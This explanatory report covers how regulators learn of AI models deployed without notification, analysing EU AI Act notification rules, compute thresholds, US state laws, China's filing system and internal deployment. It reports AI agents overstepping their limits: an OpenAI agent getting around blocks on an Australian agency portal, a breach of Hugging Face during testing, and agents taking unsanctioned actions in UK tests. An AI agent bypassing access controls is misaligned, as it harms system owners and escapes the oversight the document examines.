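# How regulators learn of and respond to AI capabilities deployed without notification

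## What it means to deploy AI without notifying a regulator

AI developers often start using a new model or system before any public authority knows it exists. *Deployment* means putting a model or system to real use, whether by releasing it to the public, offering it to selected customers or using it only internally. *Notification* means telling an authority that a model, system or incident exists. Deploying without notification can be illegal, but it is often legal because few governments require developers to tell them about their models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

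In one Australian case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, notified a government agency 84 days after an AI agent got around blocks on the agency's statistics portal. The agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching public spending on medicines on June 18, 2026. The portal belonged to Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI discovered what had happened on August 11, 54 days later, and emailed the agency on September 10, after another 30 days, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. It described the model as experimental, internal and not intended for release, as IT-Online reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), so an Australian regulator had no product on the market to examine.

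### Why regulators depend on developers

A regulator needs to know which models exist, what they can do and who uses them, and the developer is better placed than anyone else to know these things. Training a large model takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, gives this as a reason for early notification, because the provider can foresee that a model will cross a legal threshold when outsiders may not know that training has begun.

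Capabilities are even harder to see from outside. Schwab and colleagues point out that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single product reveals them. An official who inspects a tutoring app learns how the app teaches, but little about whether the underlying model can break into a server. Even the victim of an intrusion may not notice it. According to the accounts published so far, Services Australia learned from OpenAI's email that an agent had entered its portal.

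Governments have set up bodies to test models for themselves, but testing requires access, and a test result does not by itself stop a deployment. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues studied lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### The main laws and authorities

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on those models, while national market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which can apply to an AI developer that handles personal data, regardless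 of what the AI Act says.

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties starting January 1, 2027.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it published an account of nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests.

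### Notification, registration, approval and disclosure

Notification gives an authority information and leaves the developer free to proceed. Under the current text of *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The article does not require the provider to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

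Registration means entering a system in an official register, usually before it goes on the market. The AI Act's main example, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*, requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a tool that screens job applicants, to enter itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. This duty does not apply yet. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. They kept the duty itself, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

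Approval is a stronger requirement than notification, since the developer may not go ahead until somebody else agrees. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an independent assessor to check the system before it enters the EU market. The Act calls this assessor a "notified body". The term refers to a government informing the Commission that it has designated the assessor, not to a developer reporting a model.

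With public disclosure, an authority gets information the same way as everyone else, as with the risk assessments that SB 53 requires companies to publish. Disclosure is a poor substitute for notification when a particular authority needs to act. On September 16, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned model behavior, together with six reports. Tom's Hardware noted in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) that the Australian breach did not appear to be among them. The framework sets a slower process for cases that affect third parties, for security reasons.

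### Models, systems and capabilities

A *model* is the trained core, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. A *system* is something people can use, such as ChatGPT, which combines a model with an interface, tools and safeguards. A *capability* is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Legal terms follow the distinction between models and systems more closely than they follow capabilities. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, "placing on the market" applies to both models and systems, while "putting into service" applies only to systems and includes a provider's own use of them.

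Capabilities are hard to cover with any notification rule because they have no launch date. A developer may discover one months after release, or add one through an update to a system the regulator already knows about. The AI Act addresses later changes through the concept of "substantial modification", which covers an unplanned change to a system that affects its compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. If an update made a customer-service assistant much better at writing attack code, the change would seem to fall outside this definition, because the assistant's purpose would be the same and it was never a high-risk system. The provider of the underlying model may still have duties of its own.

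Legislators have sometimes deliberately left capabilities out of a law's scope. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Under its preamble, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, and the ban applies to them only when they market a system or put it into service. In contrast, a bill in the US Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department designate models by what they can do. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Counting from discovery avoids the need for a launch date, but it also gives developers an incentive not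 to look hard for dangerous activity.

### Four situations, four remedies

An authority may be uninformed for quite different reasons, and a remedy that suits one of them can be useless for another.

The simplest case is a developer that breaks a legal duty to notify, such as a provider that knows its model has crossed the EU threshold but lets the two-week notification deadline pass. The law needs no change here, but the authority needs a way to find out and the power to act. Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if the provider never notified it. Fines are the other tool, and their size matters. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

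In other cases a duty to notify exists, but the developer and the regulator can reasonably disagree about whether it applies. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own engineering can argue that the model is still in development. A regulator can answer that the two-week notification period in Article 52 starts when the model meets the threshold, or when it becomes known that it will, which may be long before any sale. Official guidance, a court ruling or clearer wording in the Act would settle this question better than a fine.

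The same dispute can also arise under new laws. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover the breach that prompted it.

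If the developer had no duty to notify a regulator, there is nothing to enforce or interpret. A legislature can create a duty, or a government can ask for a voluntary agreement in the meantime. A voluntary agreement is weak because the developer with the most to hide also has the most reason not to sign.

Finally, a developer may tell one authority, but the one that has to respond may not hear about it. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that outside researchers use to report security flaws. Officials checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. Services Australia took five more days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for cyber defense. The administrative remedy is a single contact point that developers know about and an obligation on whoever receives a report to pass it on. EU member states had until August 2, 2025 to designate their contact points under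 the AI Act, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had entries for only eight of the 27, as Marcelin reports.

Real cases can belong to more than one of these groups. A better mailbox would have saved Australia at most five of the 89 days between the breach and the report to its cyber agency. A reporting deadline might have shortened the 30 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach but had not yet written to Australia. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company accepts it should have notified the government more promptly. Only closer monitoring of its test runs would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. A duty to notify on release would not have helped, since OpenAI never planned to release the model.

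### The position in US federal law

The lack of a duty to notify regulators matters most in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other leading developers are based. No federal law generally requires an AI developer to disclose dangerous model behavior, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on September 16, 2026.

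Older rules cover some incidents, but each applies under different conditions. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A company that sees alarming behavior in a test, with no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear obligation to tell anyone.

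The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation instead. In June 2026, after Anthropic had limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, President Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft allowed 90. The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It does not create a duty to notify either, though that would be much lighter than these forms of approval.

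Several companies had already agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine new models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The government therefore sees many important models early. It is harder to judge how the new arrangement works because the testing framework is not public. The White House finalized it in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

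On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on safety standards. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reporting ends with the company's own directors, and none of the four layers sends information to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

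Congress has considered many proposals since the summer but has not enacted a general duty to notify a regulator. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside verification. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new obligations in these areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it in November so that it would displace only weaker state laws.

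Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and intend to legislate on AI. But the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of December 4, 2026, mandatory incident reporting was only one of several leading proposals, and lawmakers had not agreed on which to pass or whether federal rules should override state rules.

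## Which models and systems must be notified, and when

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission about them. These are models whose advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 sets out which models belong to this group, and Article 52 sets out when their providers must notify the Commission.

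### Which models carry systemic risk

A model belongs to the group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also belongs if the European Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, designation is for models that may carry systemic risk despite using less computing power. The Commission notes in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs.

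It is hard to tell whether a model matches the most advanced ones, especially before it exists, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The count includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the main run.

Article 52 requires providers to notify if their model has high-impact capabilities, and crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. On a literal reading, a provider whose model matched the best in the world would have to notify even if it had used little compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) currently limit the duty to providers whose model crosses the compute threshold or results from heavy modification of a model that already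 has high-impact capabilities. That would change if the Commission adopted further benchmarks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When the two weeks begin

The two-week notification period can begin before training starts, because developers plan their computing power in advance. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the provider must keep track of its compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release, and notify the Commission once it knows that the total will exceed the threshold.

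For many language models, a provider can estimate compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 arises because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the result is

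C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. About 3,100 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 days at half their peak speed, would exceed the computation threshold by 20 percent.

If training proceeds evenly over those 90 days, the model crosses the threshold on day 75. The provider knew the size of the run from its own plans, so under the guidelines it must notify the Commission no later than about two weeks into training. If the two-week period instead began when the model crossed the threshold, it would end on day 89, the day before training finishes, and the Commission would have roughly 75 fewer days of warning.

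Close to the threshold, whether a provider must notify depends on which compute it has to count. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data (training material that a model produces), even for samples the developer discards. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model plans to train it on only 8.2 trillion tokens, which takes 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer first uses another model of the same size to generate a trillion tokens of candidate text, then keeps the best tenth. Generating the text adds about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. If the developer could count only the compute for the text it kept, the model would stay below the threshold.

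Providers can leave safety testing and failed experiments out of the total. The estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30 percent, so a provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith, and not notify, when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25.

The deadline for notifying also depends on when a model reached the market. Providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk for release after August 2, 2025 had until August 16, 2025 to notify. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so the AI Office may still have no notification for a large model from early 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so for the first year it could not fine a provider that ignored the duty.

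### Contesting the classification

A notification can be very short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, explains how it calculated it, and files the notification through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The AI Office learns that a large model is coming but not necessarily what the model will be able to do. The provider supplies more detail later, under separate duties to assess and document risks.

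A provider that wants to avoid those duties can argue with its notification that its model exceeds the threshold but, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider and expects actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data and training methods.

A provider's most promising argument against classification is that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so this argument becomes easier for a model just above 10^25 as the leading models improve. A provider cannot rely on its safeguards, though. If a model could help someone build a weapon but refuses such requests, the Commission regards the refusals as managing the risk and still classifies the model as having it.

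A provider that contests the classification still has the full duties while the Commission considers its arguments. A rejection confirms that those duties applied from the moment the model qualified. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable than the provider had forecast. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, so a provider with a good case may have to comply for a long time before the duties end.

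### Designating a model that nobody notified

When the Commission designates a model that its provider never notified, the consequences depend on whether the provider was required to notify the Commission. If the model crossed the compute threshold, the provider has had the extra obligations since the crossing, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to notify. If the model is below the threshold and is designated for its capabilities or reach, the obligations start only when the provider learns of the decision. That provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

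A provider's obligations start on the same date whether or not it notifies the Commission, so failing to notify gives it no legal advantage. In practice, however, a provider that doesn't notify avoids supervision until the Commission finds out.

A public list would help outsiders spot such a provider. Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public. The Commission's page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains where to send notifications but doesn't show which models providers have notified. Article 52 sets no deadline for publishing the list. Until the list is published, a researcher who suspects that a developer has not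 notified a model has no official record to check.

### Models that the threshold misses

Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, as two well-known models show. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 37 billion as P, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released several months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR cited in the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

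V3 scored higher than the Llama model on most tests in DeepSeek's own benchmarks, although DeepSeek trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. Both models reached the market before August 2025, so neither developer had to notify immediately. If the companies released them today, only Meta would have to notify. The Commission would have to designate DeepSeek's model to bring it under the same rules.

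Modified models raise a different difficulty, because a company can change a model's behavior with very little training. The European Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model carried systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission.

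For the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model above, a third of the original compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the original compute, and that little fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a much smaller modification had significantly changed the systemic risk, but a company has little reason to make that argument itself.

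The Commission counts everything that the original provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. If the provider has already notified the model and later makes it much better at hacking through additional training, it does not have to notify the Commission again under Article 52. It still has to keep assessing the model's risks and updating its documentation.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce a capable model with little countable compute. A provider has to count the compute used to generate unpublished training text, but not the compute used to train the larger model. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model might be trained on 10 trillion tokens, a trillion of which come from a 400-billion-parameter model. Training would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text about 8 × 10^23, for a total of about 2.6 ×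 10^24. The smaller model would be well below the threshold even if the larger one was far above it.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

A provider can improve a model without further training by giving it more time to reason before it answers, connecting it to better tools or having many copies work together. These changes add no training compute, so they could greatly increase what the product can do without bringing it closer to the threshold.

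### The dispute over the threshold

The best argument for using compute is that a developer knows it before training begins. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so a rule based on test results would not provide the early warning that Article 52 does. Compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number that is fairly easy to estimate. The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable basis currently available.

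Critics reply that regulators care about what a model can do, and that the link between compute and capability is weakening. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) as undermining compute thresholds. A rule based on capability would cover a model like DeepSeek's. But it would require tests that stay difficult as models improve, and it would discourage developers from looking hard for capabilities, as a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does.

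The LexisNexis summary also raises the option of regulating developers instead of individual models. A large developer would then have to keep the regulator informed about all its important work, including distilled models and updates. This would avoid arguments over which computations to count, but "large developer" is hard to define. Revenue is easy to verify, but a new laboratory with billions in investment and no product has none. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, although companies would have some freedom to decide what counts as research.

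Much of the political debate has been about whether 10^25 is too low. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law (ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision.

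The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already brought together outside experts to study the question, and one of the six resulting reports deals with compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). On its page for providers, the Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review".

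A higher threshold would spare the AI Office and smaller developers from dealing with models that are large but no longer advanced, which matters if the office is short of staff. But it would still leave out efficient models below 10^25, along with some models that the current threshold covers. At 10^26, for instance, neither the 1.2 × 10^25 model in the example nor Llama 3 405B would reach the threshold.

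Compute is still the best trigger for a first notification, because no other measure is available so early. Requiring a second notification when tests or later training reveal a major new capability would cover much of what compute misses. The Commission can already add benchmarks to Article 51, so it could move toward this system without waiting for Parliament to rewrite the Act.

### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

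The rules on AI systems, as opposed to models, also depend on companies classifying their own products. The Act normally treats certain uses of AI as high-risk in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. But Article 6(3) allows a provider to conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts job applications by language might qualify. Article 49(2) still requires the provider to register the system in the EU database, so authorities can see who has used the exemption.

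On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus. It said it aimed to reduce the registration burden for systems that perform tasks it does not consider high-risk. Sixty civil society organizations, public authorities and individuals asked legislators to reject the deletion. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that signed the request, argues in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that regulators would find it harder to identify risky systems, and that companies would save only about €100 by not registering, according to the Commission's own estimate.

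EDRi opposed the whole Omnibus, but its objection to this part is strong. A provider that wrongly exempts itself avoids the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The register lets officials pick out doubtful entries and request the assessments behind them, which is a considerable benefit for €100. Without it, an authority would have to learn of the system some other way before it could ask how the provider had reached its conclusion.

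The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement in the final law but reduced the information providers must submit. The law's preamble describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers must still document their assessments before putting a system on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see this documentation.

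The amended Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Even once the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, the register will be incomplete, because a company that never considers whether its product falls into one of the high-risk areas will not register it, even as exempt.

### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 has a higher compute threshold and a later deadline than the EU. Schwab and colleagues note that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the example model would need more than eight times as much compute to fall under it. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic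 risk.

A Californian official may therefore first read about a model on the day it goes on sale, whereas the AI Office should receive its notification around the start of training. But the summary of risk assessments required by SB 53 is much more informative than the compute estimate sent to the AI Office. SB 53 also handles updates better, because a developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model.

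As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it also requires large developers to register with the state. Officials will therefore know which companies to watch, though they may not know what those companies are training.

### Filing in China

In China, the duty to notify depends on a service's potential influence on the public rather than on a compute threshold. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilize people have had to file information about those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services with the same potential influence, such as public chatbots, and added a security assessment.

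In practice, the Chinese authorities examine a generative AI service before it opens to the public, so the procedure is closer to approval than to notification. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. The regulator publishes their names in a list comparable to the one that Article 52(6) requires in the EU. But the generative AI rules do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train an extremely capable model for its own research without having to file it.

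### The former US reporting duty

For fifteen months, the United States had a federal duty similar to Article 52. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to report to the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft and the results of red-team tests. The government could therefore learn both that a model existed and what dangers it posed. Neither an EU notification nor a Californian transparency report provides both on its own. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to demand information from industry.

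The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Even a small model of this kind could be dangerous if it helped someone design a pathogen. Lowering the threshold for a particular type of data takes capability into account while keeping the early warning that compute provides. The EU has no equivalent.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report every quarter. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Trump could end the reporting duty by revoking the order because Congress had never written the duty into law.

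## Whether use inside the company counts as deployment

Developers commonly use a new model inside the company before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives several examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and Anthropic's staff made substantial use of Claude Opus 4.7 before customers had access to it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

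Employees can start using a model before customers do because the developer has to add safeguards before selling it to strangers, whereas it knows its own staff and controls their computers. A developer may also keep its best model to itself, since a model that speeds up research gives it an advantage that it would lose by selling access to competitors.

The version of a model that employees use can be riskier than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. If an internal agent pursues the wrong goal, the damage could carry over into the next model.

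A duty that begins at release does not cover earlier internal use. If SB 53 had applied to GPT-4, OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report until after six months of internal use. A developer that never released its model would not have to publish one at all.

### Three gaps in four laws

Kwon and Casper compare the EU AI Act and its code of practice with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The EU code sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU Act. The Senate bill, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights for evaluation. Kwon and Casper find that in all four, the scope is unclear, assessments fall behind systems that keep changing, and regulators lack the information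 they need to use their powers.

The Senate bill has the clearest gap in scope. It requires anyone who develops an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce to cooperate with evaluations, and such use could include a company's own research. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, and it prohibits only deploying a system without complying. A developer that kept its system in-house could therefore refuse to cooperate without breaching that prohibition. California and New York also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they add separate duties for internal use. Some of these duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company cannot tell whether hours of use, the number of staff using the model or their reliance on it matters most.

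Assessments fall behind because internal systems have no release dates. Customers want a stable product, but a company can retrain its internal model every week, connect it to new tools or make specialized copies. In the EU, California and New York, the developer largely decides which changes count. The EU code requires providers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained tools or more computing power to run on. California and New York combine quarterly summaries with criteria that each developer writes for itself.

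Suppose a developer treats an update as material if it raises the model's score on a test by 5 percent. Thirteen weekly updates of 2 percent each would raise the score by 29 percent in a quarter, but none of them would count as material. The developer could catch the cumulative increase by comparing each version with the last one it assessed, instead of with the previous week's.

The lack of information is harder to fix. A regulator can demand documents only from a developer that the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out whether the law covers the developer. Regulators can also learn about public products from users, journalists and researchers, but internal systems lack these sources. New York's register solves only part of the problem, because it lists developers and not their models.

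Kwon and Casper say that when a model stays internal, the EU's AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the provider places it on the market. This seems inconsistent with their own reading of the Act, that most internal models doing real work count as placed on the market. If that reading is right, providers already owe detailed reports on those models, and the AI Office has to find out who has failed to submit one.

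### When a model is "placed on the market"

Whether the AI Act covers internal models depends first on Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. On a simple reading, a company that uses a model only internally has not placed it on the market, so the Act does not cover that model.

Pistillo's main reply is that a model has to be part of an AI system to do useful work, and a provider's own use of a system in the Union counts as putting it into service. According to Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts it into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. On this reading, a developer that gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent built on an unreleased model has placed the model on the EU market.

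The same recital contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. A provider's duties do not apply if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception would hardly cover an agent that writes the software a developer sells. It would more likely cover a model that drafts internal memos. The case of a model that only helps to design its successor could be argued either way.

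Another weakness is that recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses this rule against a different recital, which seems to widen the exemption for research. A developer could use the same rule against Recital 97, arguing that Article 2 deliberately leaves out putting models into service.

Under a broader reading that does not need the recital, use in the provider's own business could also count as making a model available. The Act defines that term as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo finds this reading less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

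Geography may matter more than either argument, because most leading developers are American. It is unclear what use "in the Union" means when the servers and nearly all the staff are in California. The Act applies to AI systems abroad if people in the EU use their output, such as research results that a company shares with its European staff. But this provision covers only systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to providers of models. Covering only the system would achieve little for a coding agent, because coding agents are not normally high-risk under the Act.

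### What the research exemptions cover

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo argues that entering service includes internal use, which would mean the exemption ends when employees start using the system for real work. If only outside use counts, the exemption lasts until release.

A developer may still be testing a model that its engineers already use for ordinary work. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption would no longer protect that model. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so OpenAI's case could depend on whether staff were already using the unreleased model that way.

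Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but it is narrower. It exempts models and systems that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the system is in use. The Act doesn't define either term, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production.

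By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, or a small model built to make its internal workings easier to understand. It would not cover a system that a company uses to train its next product more efficiently. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and basic research often ends up in products. Even so, the word "sole" should exclude most leading internal models, since a model that both studies proteins and writes the company's software has more than one purpose.

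### Duties before release and without release

The duties on systemic risk begin well before a model goes on sale. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission said in September 2026 that they apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Signatories to the code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life.

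These statements do not settle whether the duties apply to a model that the provider never releases. According to Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. One reading that reconciles this with lifelong duties is that release brings a model under the Act, and the provider must then have managed its risks from the beginning. But a company can decide whether to release a model after training it. On this reading, it could use the model internally for a year and then retire it without ever having had any obligations to the AI Office.

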